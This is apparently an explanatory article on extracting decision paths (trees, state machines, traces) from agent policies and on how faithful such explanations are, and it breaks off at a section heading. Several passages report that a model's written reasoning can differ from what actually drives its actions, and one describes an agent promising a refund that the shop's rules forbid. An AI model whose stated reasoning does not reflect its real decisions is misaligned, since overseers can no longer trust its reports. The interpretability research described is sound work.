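# Extracting decision paths from multi-step AI agents

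## What is a decision path, and when does it explain an agent's behaviour?

A decision path is a discrete sequence of conditions, states or choices offered to explain how an agent reached an action or an outcome. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives the result. Examples include a program that balances a pole on a moving cart and a customer-service assistant built on a large language model, which is a neural network that learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Much of the choosing in such systems happens inside the network, as a very large number of arithmetic operations that nobody can read as reasons. A decision path gives a short account instead, such as "the order arrived 12 days ago, so the agent paid the refund".

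A decision path could describe the agent's pattern of choices, the log of what happened, or the computation that produced the choice. Whether it explains anything depends on which of these it is meant to describe, since a path can be right about the pattern and the log but wrong about the computation.

### The agent loop

Most methods for explaining machine-learning models grew up around a single prediction, in which a system receives an input x and returns y = f(x). With an agent, as Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue, the thing that needs explaining is a whole trajectory:

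τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes, and o_t is the observation it receives in return. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence, and an early mistake may cause problems many steps later.

For a language-model agent, the actions are usually tool calls and messages to the user, and the observations are tool outputs and the user's replies, as in the customer-service tasks of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026). A tool is an outside function the agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a shell command. The agent's state differs from the state of the world. In the business tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), the agent sees the dialogue and the tool results but never the customer database itself, so anything it gets right about a customer's records is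 either a lucky guess or came from an observation.

A policy is the rule or network that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. It usually works within a pipeline, which is the arrangement of policies, tools and ordinary code that together produce the behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the same language model can behave differently when the tools or the routing around it change, so explaining "the agent" means explaining a pipeline. A run is one execution of the pipeline on one task, and a trace is the ordered log of that run, including its messages, tool calls, results and any written reasoning.

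### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can call "verify", which checks the customer's identity, and "lookup", which fetches the order. It then ends the run with "refund" or "deny". The shop's rules allow a refund if the identity checks out and the order arrived no more than 30 days ago.

Real test suites use agents much like this. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, the retail agent's written rules require it to authenticate the customer first, make at most one tool call at a time and deny requests that break the rules. *LifeMem* (2026) reproduces a run from an earlier benchmark in the same family. In that run, the agent finds a customer's account from a name and postcode, fetches the order, files a return for a kettle and a clock, and reports that it has done so.

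In the example, a customer named Dana asks for her money back on order 1042, a $40 kettle.

| Step | What the agent has to go on | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dana's message | verify(Dana) | identity confirmed |
| 1 | the message and the confirmed identity | lookup(1042) | arrived 12 days ago, $40 |
| 2 | the message and both results | refund(1042) | run ends |

### Three kinds of path for one request

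A decision tree is a flowchart of questions. Reading starts at the top question, the root, and each answer leads to another question until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. When a tree serves as a policy, the agent goes back to the root at every step. At step 0 the answer to "identity confirmed?" is no, and the path ends at once in "verify". At step 2 it runs further:

identity confirmed → order details known → arrived ≤ 30 days ago → refund

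Such a tree is often a surrogate, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the real policy. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted trees to a policy for balancing a pole on a cart. They read a complete rule from a seven-node tree: push the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071.

Offering a path of this kind means claiming that every request that meets its conditions gets the same action. It also means claiming that the neighbouring branch shows what the agent would have done if Dana had waited 45 days.

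Even for the tree, though, not every condition on a path is a reason for the result. Suppose the shop refunds items over $100 only within 14 days, and the tree checks price first. A $250 coat that arrived 12 days ago follows the path "price over $100, arrived ≤ 14 days ago, refund". The price doesn't affect the result, since a cheap item that arrived 12 days ago also gets a refund. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) treats a condition as redundant if the remaining ones still contradict every path that leads to a different answer. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) defines shortened explanations using only the conditions on the path, so one shortened rule applies to every case that ends at that leaf.

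A state machine is a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them, and a run is a route through it. Dana's route looks like this:

Start —(verify: confirmed)→ Identified —(lookup: within 30 days)→ Eligible —(refund)→ Closed

The state machine adds to the tree the assumption that once the agent is in Eligible, how it got there makes no difference to what it does next. If the agent is less likely to pay when a customer failed a first identity check and passed a second, the machine is wrong unless Eligible is split into two states.

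The machine's origin also matters, because a graph of permitted moves can look exactly like a graph of the moves an agent actually makes. Singh and colleagues build a graph in which each node is a tool and an arrow joins two tools if the second may validly follow the first. They infer the arrows from the tools' definitions, their behaviour in use and the domain's rules, then check the graph by hand. A route through this graph is a permitted procedure, which an agent may or may not follow.

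The remaining kind of path is the ordered record of one run:

verify(Dana): confirmed; lookup(1042): arrived 12 days ago; refund(1042)

This describes what happened, and doesn't predict what would happen with the next customer or with Dana at 45 days. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a full entry for a tool call includes the chosen tool, the declared format of its inputs, the values the agent passed, the result, and the later steps that used the result. Logs tend to be weakest on that last item. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentTrails* that developers typically store runs chronologically, which hides which steps depended on which. In Dana's run, "verify" comes before "lookup", but her message already contained the order number, so the lookup may not have used anything the identity check returned.

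### Which parts are already discrete

Some of this pipeline needs no extraction. A tool call is a name and a few values, and a programmer can read the branches in the routing code that determine which tools are available or which instructions the model receives.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) includes an example run in which such code matters. A customer returns a tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the $989.70 refund to go to a Mastercard. The shop's rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card already on file. The model tells the customer that it will refund the Mastercard, but a layer of code blocks the proposed change and sends the reason back to the model. The gift card payment explains why the refund was blocked, because the code checks for it.

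The network that picks the call converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a score for each possible next fragment of text. The choice of the word "refund" is based on those scores. The output is discrete, but the network contains no explicit rule such as "if arrived ≤ 30 days ago".

So some links in Dana's path can be better established than others. If the shop's code refuses every refund until "verify" has returned a confirmation, then the code itself establishes the link from "identity confirmed" to "refund". The link from "12 days" to "refund" depends on what happens inside the network, so it is still a hypothesis.

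### Predicting, recording and naming the cause

Someone who presents a decision path may be making any of three claims, and it is often unclear which.

One is that the path predicts the action. The usual measure is agreement, the share of tested situations in which the surrogate T and the original policy f choose the same action:

agreement = (number of test situations x with T(x) = f(x)) / (number of test situations)

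Many papers use "fidelity" to mean how often an extracted model agrees with the original policy. For the pole-balancing policy, Bastani and colleagues report 86.8% agreement for a tree of 31 nodes. When that tree controlled the cart, it earned an estimated reward of 190, against 200 for the original policy.

Another claim is that the path is faithful to the record, meaning it correctly states what the trace shows was done and found. The outcome of a run is not enough to verify this. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. One fault was paying a refund without the required eligibility check. On full-price orders, the customer still received the right amount, and the closing message was identical. A language model that saw only the request and the closing message flagged these runs exactly as often as the correct runs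 they came from. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of the faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs. Someone who reconstructs a path from the outcome could easily include a check that never took place.

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) aim for this second kind of truth and call their explanations "trace-faithful". They acknowledge that an explanation cannot cover anything the trace did not record.

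The strongest claim is that the path is faithful to the computation, meaning that its steps caused the network's choices. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. Dana's path is highly plausible, since a reader who knows the shop's own rule will tend to accept the path just because it repeats that rule.

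According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people infer a cause from agreement because much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a surrogate that always matched the network's predictions would also use the same reasoning process. The refund agent shows how this assumption can fail.

### How the path can be right about everything except the cause

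Suppose the network was trained on old cases in which customers with recent orders wrote short messages, while those who asked late wrote long, pleading ones. It learned to grant refunds when the message was short and deny them when it was long. The shop then tests it on more requests with the same pattern.

| | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrived 12 days ago** | refund (tested) | deny (never tested) |
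| **Arrived 45 days ago** | refund (never tested) | deny (tested) |

The 30-day tree agrees with the network on every tested request. Dana's record is also accurate. The agent did look up the order, which had arrived 12 days before, and did pay the refund. But the delivery date did not influence the choice. If her message stays the same and the lookup result is changed to 45 days, the agent still pays the refund. Changing one thing and checking whether the choice changes is called an intervention, and it is the basic test of a causal claim.

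The log here is complete, and its first entry is the true cause, Dana's brief message. But the path presents the wrong entries as reasons.

Written reasoning does not solve this problem. The model may well write "the order is within 30 days, so a refund is due" before it issues the refund. A path that quotes this sentence is faithful to the record, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such reasoning is self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour.

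In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define two standards for driving systems that write out their reasoning before they steer. The strict standard requires the stated reasoning to cause the action, so if someone overwrites the stated manoeuvre "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right. The weaker standard requires only that scene, reasoning and action be consistent. They show that any system that meets the strict standard also meets the weaker one, but a system can meet the weaker one alone, because a network can write consistent reasoning and compute the action by a route that bypasses it. They also compared one driving model before and after further training on its driving, using 200 samples. The steering often improved where the stated reasoning had stayed the same or become worse, which suggests that the two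 are only loosely connected, though the researchers call the result inconclusive.

The message-length agent is an invented, extreme example, but milder versions exist. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told language models to rewrite real consumer complaints in different social styles without changing any facts, then gave the results to three automated decision systems. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact, but decisions still differed among those in which two independent checkers found no such change. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style. They made single decisions, without tools or multiple steps, but the results suggest that a path built from the facts of a case will usually identify the main influence, and that wording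 can change the decision in a few cases in every hundred.

Other influences are even less likely to appear in a normal decision path. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested retail agents on requests that the shop's rules left ambiguous. In all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused most often and those with a "very helpful" persona least often, although the association was modest. Small details can also affect which tool an agent chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models pairs of email tools that did the same job. Renaming one tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, whereas renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. When tools differed only in their names, the models often took whichever came first in the list. A log entry naming the email tool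 the agent called would be correct in every one of these runs, but it would not show why the agent chose that tool.

Whether a path needs to explain an agent's behaviour or only predict it depends on the use. A shop that wants to forecast next week's refunds can use a path that only predicts, provided next week's customers write like last week's. If customers start using a chatbot to draft their messages, and the short ones become long, the forecast will fail, and only someone who knew the real cause of the refunds could have foreseen it.

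Faithfulness to the computation can also be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because a readable account approximates the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an account is, and for which inputs. Suppose a refund network gives the delivery date a lot of weight and the wording a little. The 30-day path may name the cause correctly for an order that arrived 12 or 90 days ago, but fail for one that arrived 29 days ago, where a single phrase is enough to turn a refund into a denial.

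## How is a decision path read off a neural policy?

A neural network contains no decision tree, so researchers have to build one. They usually do this by distillation, which trains a surrogate model to imitate the network's outputs. They record which action the network chooses in many situations, then fit a decision tree that predicts those choices. The path for a given decision is the route from the tree's root to a leaf.

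A tree can only test features that somebody has listed. For the refund agent, these might include whether the identity is confirmed, how long ago the order arrived, what it cost and how many words the customer wrote. If nobody lists the word count, no tree can show that the network pays refunds to people who write briefly. Much of the research therefore uses games and simulated robots, where a short list of positions and speeds describes the situation.

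### Letting the tree make mistakes

CART, a standard program for growing decision trees, starts with all the recorded examples at the root. It tries every feature and cut-off, and splits the examples into two groups using the pair that best separates them by action. It then splits each resulting group the same way, without revising earlier splits, until every group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit.

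The simplest method is to let the network run the refund desk for a while and fit a decision tree to the log. But once the tree runs the desk, it can make mistakes the network never made. Suppose it sometimes looks up an order before verifying the customer. The network always verifies first, so the log has no example of what to do with an unverified customer's order details. The tree's next action is then more or less arbitrary, and over a long run one mistake leads to more.

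DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method from 2011 that deals with this by collecting examples from the tree's own runs. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out the loop in *MAVIPER*. At the refund desk it would go like this:

1. The network handles a batch of requests. The log pairs each state with the network's action, and CART grows a first tree from these pairs.
2. The tree handles the next batch, mistakes included.
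3. The network labels every state the tree reached with the action it would have taken there. For "order known, identity unconfirmed", the label is "verify".
4. The new pairs join all the old ones in a pool, and CART grows a new tree from the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the tree that does best in test runs is the result.

DAgger covers the states that the agent's actions lead to, but it doesn't affect which customers turn up. So if recent orders and short messages always occur together, the tree can still split on the wrong one.

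### Weighting the states where mistakes are expensive

DAgger weights every disagreement between tree and network equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how this can go wrong, using an example that is essentially a corridor. The agent starts in the middle. The best prize is behind a door just before the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the network only at the door but wins nothing, while one that always walks right wins nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

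Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the DAgger loop but weights each state in the pool by how much a wrong action there could cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it takes action a now and follows the network afterwards. V(s) is the total it can expect if it also follows the network now. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst available action now. Some networks choose actions by estimating Q, so VIPER can use those estimates. If a network only gives a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q.

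At the last step of a refund run, the agent can only refund or deny. Suppose the network would pay in both of these cases:

| Request | Value of "refund" | Value of "deny" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 mug | 10 | 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| $900 sofa | 10 | −90 | 10 − (−90) = 100 |

Refusing the mug loses the shop a little goodwill, while refusing the sofa starts a dispute with the customer's bank. So when VIPER draws a new training set from the pool before growing each tree, a sofa request is 100 times as likely to be drawn as a mug request. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 requests like the mug and 50 like the sofa, and the tree has room for one more question, which can correct its answers for only one group. Without weights, the question would be used for the mugs because there are more of them. With weights, the 50 sofa requests count as much as 5,000 mug requests, so the question is used for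 the sofas.

With more than two actions, the weight can overstate the danger. A state gets a high weight if any action there would be disastrous, even if the tree's actual mistake is harmless.

The weights also affect how well the paths explain the network. VIPER gives less weight to errors that do little harm, so its path for Dana's $40 kettle may reflect the network less accurately than its path for a sofa.

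Bastani and colleagues prove that this weighting gives a better guarantee than plain DAgger. In tasks where a single mistake can forfeit all later reward, DAgger's bound on the lost reward grows with the square of the run's length. With the weights, the bound grows linearly with the length, provided the imitator is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't cover decision trees because it requires a smoother learning problem than growing a tree. For trees, the method is a heuristic supported by experiments.

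In those experiments, Bastani and colleagues distilled networks for four tasks. These included cart-pole, the pole-balancing task from earlier; a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent; and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
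| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The cart-pole tree has a single test with two outcomes. On Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20 out of 21, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed 127.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, later repeated the comparison on Atari Pong and found that trees of the same size did about equally well on average with and without the weights. They suggest that their network's Q-values may have been poor estimates, or that their result differs because of how they built and limited their trees. The tenfold saving is therefore a result for one set-up and may not hold for a different network.

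The toy Pong tree also shows how a tree can differ from its network even when both have perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a program can check them exhaustively, and they used such a program to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. The original network did not fail in that position, so anyone who had read the tree's path there as an account of the network would have blamed the network for a fault that distillation introduced. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

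### Reading one path

Suppose the shop has distilled its refund agent, and the request is for the $250 coat that arrived 12 days ago. At the last step, the coat's route through the tree might be:

identity confirmed → order details known → arrived ≤ 30 days ago → price over $100 → arrived ≤ 14 days ago → refund

The price question and the first date question are redundant, so the path shortens to "identity confirmed, order known, arrived ≤ 14 days ago". Before offering this path as an explanation, the shop should run the network on the same request. If the output is a denial, the tree is wrong for this request and the path doesn't explain the network's decision. An account of the whole run consists of one such path for each step.

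Since a path is a list of inequalities, a computer can also calculate how close a case is to a different outcome. For every leaf with another action, it finds the nearest state that meets all the conditions on that leaf's path. The tree's output would change to a refusal if the coat had arrived 15 days ago, so the case is three days from a refusal. Bastani and colleagues did this calculation for five states of Atari Pong, and each took just under three seconds with the 769-node tree. A checking tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. However, the calculation measures the distance to the tree's boundary, and the network's boundary could be somewhere else.

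A path can be misleading even when the tree and the original policy always agree. Kohler and colleagues distilled a policy they already understood, an expert's schedule for fertilising maize that gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The extracted program chose the same dose as the expert every time, but none of its tests uses the date alone. One checks whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. If "nitrogen" is the total applied so far, this test picks out the days of the second and third doses. After the first dose, it first becomes true on day 45, when 27 − 45 = −18. After the second, it first becomes true on day 80, when 62 − 80 = −18.

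Someone reading that path would probably conclude that the expert was responding to a shortage of nitrogen, when the expert was following a calendar. Kohler and colleagues take a more favourable view, pointing out that the features the program relies on fit agronomic principles, and an agricultural expert agreed.

### When a tree is too large to follow

Anyone can trace a single path through the 769-node Pong tree, since a balanced tree of that size has only about nine questions on each path. Understanding how the agent plays in general requires knowing several hundred paths and how they fit together. Kohler and colleagues therefore object to calling VIPER's larger trees interpretable. Although a computer can always list the conditions that led to an action, a person can't work through the tree and predict what the agent will do.

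Researchers often call a policy "simulatable" if a person can do that, but they haven't agreed on how large a tree can be and still qualify. Milani and colleagues allow at most six questions on a path, which still permits 64 leaves. They study teams of agents and use one tree for each agent. Because the right action for one agent may depend on what the others do, their method grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and discards training states in which too few of the trees are likely to act correctly. In three simulated tasks, these teams coordinated better than teams whose trees were grown separately. However, a person following the team's behaviour has to keep several trees in mind at once.

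One way to get a readable tree is to fix its size in advance and search for the best tree of that size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) limited their trees to three questions on a path, or at most seven in total, and used an optimisation program to find the tree that earns the most reward. In 8 of 13 small test environments, the resulting tree came close to the best possible policy. In one of them, where a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid, the seven-question tree did as well as a 68-question tree that copied the best policy exactly.

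Vos and Verwer also show why imitation does badly when the tree has to be small. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. On a 12-by-12 grid, VIPER's small tree scored 0.19 and theirs scored 0.68, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the best possible. The policy that VIPER copied often passed through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's few questions on that side. The remaining questions were too few to avoid the holes on the left, so the agent kept falling into them and never reached the right-hand side.

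The search needs a complete description of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action, and it slows down sharply as the number of states grows. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80. These trees are also not built to imitate a network. A shop could replace its refund agent with such a tree, but the tree's paths would not explain why the old agent paid Dana.

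Kohler and colleagues still used imitation but changed the form of the tree. Their method, INTERPRETER, turns each distilled tree into a short Python program of nested if-else statements. The conditions in these statements can compare two features, for example by subtracting a player's previous position from the current one to find which way the player is moving. An ordinary tree needs many separate cut-offs to approximate such a comparison. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they imitated in six of eight Atari games. They did not match the networks in Tennis, or on two simulated walking and hopping robots.

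People can edit such a program as well as read it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score rewards shooting enemies but not bringing rescued divers to the surface, so the agents rarely surfaced with a diver. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the top of the program that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver on board. The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

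Their Pong program provides a real example of the same problem as the refund agent's reliance on message length. One of its six questions is about the height of the opponent's paddle, which in normal play is 99.9% correlated with the height of the ball. Policies that rely on the opponent's position do badly in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. When the researchers changed the question to use the ball's height instead, the program played well in both versions of the game.

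This repaired the program but did not change the network. The program also cannot prove that the network relies on the opponent's position. Because the correlation is so high, CART can predict the network's moves equally well from either height and may pick one almost by chance. The path gives a reason to test the network in the modified game, which would settle the question.

There is little evidence on whether people find the programs readable. In a study by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods and gave INTERPRETER the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. The study didn't include anyone outside the field.

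### Actions that vary smoothly

The refund agent picks from a short list of actions, but a robot's controller may have to choose any force between −3 and 3. An ordinary tree handles this badly because each leaf holds a single fixed number. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, demonstrate the problem on a cart that balances a pole. They trained a network that applied smoothly varying forces, then distilled it into a tree with at most seven questions on a path. They added random noise to the network's actions, rather than use DAgger, so that the log would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree a feature they designed, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rotation speed.

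The tree matched the network's task success, keeping the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. But the network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and pushing the other, which could wear out the motor on a real machine. Because of this difference, a path through the tree may give a poor account of what the network does near the balance point.

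*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the fixed number in each leaf with a weighted sum of the features, so the action can change gradually within a leaf. Its splits are "oblique", meaning that a single split can combine several features. A diagonal boundary in position and speed then takes one split instead of a long series.

The method first runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that very common states don't dominate. It then creates new states by adding small random changes to the cluster centres, and records the network's action in each. Next, it searches for the splits that let simple formulas fit these actions best on either side, and drops any feature that hardly affects the fit. It merges neighbouring leaves into one rule if a single formula fits both nearly as well as two separate ones. The method repeats these steps in a DAgger-style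 loop, adding states where the rules and the network differ widely.

For Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the method produced two rules that performed as well as the network. With position x and velocity v both scaled to run from 0 to 1, they are:

- If the state meets any of three linear conditions, push with force 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, push with force 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

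The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the two rules push the car in opposite directions. This is an unusually clear account of a neural controller. After merging, though, a path is no longer a single route from root to leaf. The first rule covers states from several branches of the original tree and applies when any of three conditions holds.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared their rules with ordinary trees on nine control tasks. The ordinary trees were also trained in a DAgger loop, but without VIPER's weights. Size here is the count of conditions and of numbers in the formulas.

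| Task | ORCAID: share of network's reward | ORCAID: size | Ordinary tree: share of network's reward | Ordinary tree: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 |

The gain is largest on the tasks where small errors in force make the robot fall. But the rules for the half-cheetah contain 3,215 numbers, more than anyone could hold in mind, and still lose more than a fifth of the network's reward. Cubist, another rule-learning method, kept 85% of the reward on that task but used 7,500 numbers.

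A small model can be hard to read too. One of the models for Swimmer, a jointed robot that moves through fluid, divides all the robot's states by a single test of whether a weighted sum of two joint angles and three speeds is above 0.4. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to work from the formula and pictures of the robot to interpret one side as the folded position, possibly the power stroke, and the other as the recovery stroke.

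ORCAID's rules also have a use that does not depend on people understanding them. Swimmer is symmetrical, so a rule for one side should work in mirror image on the other. Forcing mirrored rules on the network raised its reward in 61% of trials, by 4.2% at best, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry. Six language models rated the rules as more readable than ordinary trees on most tasks, but no people took part, so whether people find the rules easier to understand is still untested.

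### Having a language model explain the path

Even a correct path can be tedious to read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a path with 32 conditions from a simulated search-and-rescue task. Thirteen conditions only rule out rooms where the engineer might be, and five do the same for a medic. Two others put rubble in particular rooms, and the action is "engineer moves east". A human expert summarized the path by saying that the engineer seemed to be looking for rubble and was heading for the nearer pile. That is a sensible reading, but the tree does not mark any of the 32 conditions as the reason for the move.

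Zhang and colleagues use a language model to summarise the decision path. They distil the agent into a tree with DAgger, take the root-to-leaf path for the current state, and turn each condition into a sentence. The prompt contains these sentences, the agent's action, a description of the task, three sample explanations by a human expert, and a statement that the listed features are directly related to why the agent acted. The model's summary therefore assumes that the path gives the agent's reasons, which the model cannot check.

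The method was tested on a search-and-rescue task, Pacman and BabyAI. In the search-and-rescue task, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms, and victims may be hidden under rubble that only the engineer can clear. BabyAI is a grid world where the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects.

The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand. In search and rescue, agents following the "Search" strategy explore every room before they clear rubble or treat anyone. Under "Rescue", they deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and under "Fixed", they walk a set route and ignore everything else. Because the researchers wrote the policies, they knew the true reason for every action and could check whether the explanations were right. But the experiments don't test whether the explanations are faithful to a neural network, the kind of agent the method is meant for.

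The distilled trees chose the same action as the policies 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI. The system explains an action only when the tree and the agent agree, so it leaves about a quarter of the agent's actions in BabyAI unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues compared three prompts. The first contained the decision path, the second replaced it with a sample of the agent's past states and actions, and the third gave only the current state and action. Four language models wrote explanations from these prompts, and a fifth, GPT-4o, ranked them against the known reasons. GPT-4o placed the path-based explanations first in nearly every comparison.

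An expert also scored GPT-4's explanations for search and rescue by hand, with 20 explanations in most categories. The scores below are the share of explanations that named the right strategy. In "ambiguous" states, the current action fits both Search and Rescue, and only the next action distinguishes them.

| Strategy and situation | With the path | With past states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
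| Search, ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Search, distant goal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rescue, distant goal | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fixed route | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the first row occurred because GPT-4, when it read about victims and rubble, assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. That guess is often right for a Rescue agent but always wrong for a Search agent. The decision path corrected it because a Search agent's path is mostly about which rooms remain unexplored. A newer language model might learn more from the past actions than GPT-4 did, but no model could do better than guess from the current state alone, because the ambiguous states were designed to fit both strategies.

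The path was less helpful on details. For Search agents with a distant goal, the explanations identified the right strategy 90% of the time but the right room only 25% of the time. The path is also little help in predicting the agent's next action. When a Rescue agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the past states and actions. The conditions on a path concern the current choice and no longer apply once the agent has cleared the rubble.

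Correct predictions did not always come with correct explanations. For agents on the fixed route, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly more often from past actions (65%) than from the decision path (40%), because it noticed that the agent kept going north and south. It recognised the agent's strategy in only 5% of those cases.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. The participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were more accurate with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on past actions, or the bare list of conditions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the path-based explanations and those written by a human expert, though with so few participants the study could have missed a modest difference.

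People preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones. They showed no clear preference between path-based explanations and those based on past actions, even though the past-action explanations had helped them less. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent.

The participants also had to mark anything in the explanations that was false. Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a victim in an empty room, and GPT-4 did so much less often when it was given the path. But the statements that participants marked as false were not significantly related to the ones that were false. The invented facts also had no significant effect on participants' predictions, so the task gave them no sign that anything was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have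 to prevent such errors because readers can't be relied on to catch them.

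## How is a path recovered when the policy has memory?

The refund agent's tree could check at every step whether the customer's identity was confirmed, but many policies receive only the latest observation and have to store anything else they need. Suppose the refund agent works this way, and some customers start by clicking a link in their order email, which shows the agent the order record before it has verified them. The agent can then see "order 1042, arrived 12 days ago, $40" whether or not it verified Dana a step earlier. It should pay her if it did and verify her now if it didn't.

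The record is identical in both situations, so a tree that reads only the record must give the same answer in both, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. If 70% of these records appear after verification, the tree that agrees with the network most often always pays, including in the 30% of cases where nobody has checked the customer. Adding "identity confirmed earlier?" to the features would solve the problem, but only someone who already knew what the network stores would think to add it.

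### A machine with an action in each state

A Moore machine is a state machine with an action attached to each state. Each observation moves the machine to a new state, and the agent then takes that state's action. The machine below handles both kinds of request but omits late orders and failed identity checks.

| State | Action | If it sees a message only | If it sees "identity confirmed" | If it sees a recent order |
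|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Ask | | Hold |
| Ask | verify | | Fetch | |
| Fetch | lookup | | | Pay |
| Hold | verify | | Pay | |
| Pay | refund | | | |

The same order record moves the agent from Fetch to Pay, but from Start to Hold. If Dana writes a message, her path is Start → Ask → Fetch → Pay. If she clicks the link, it is Start → Hold → Pay. Ask and Hold have the same action but have to stay separate, because a confirmed identity should lead to a lookup after Ask and a refund after Hold.

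How much a policy has to store depends on what it will see later. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. It acts the same while waiting whatever it saw, but it needs two bits of memory. It needs one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. If the slot will be displayed again before the placement, the robot doesn't need to store it during the wait. Likewise, if the shop's order page always showed whether the customer was verified, the refund agent would need no memory at this step, and a tree would be enough.

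### Turning a network's memory into discrete states

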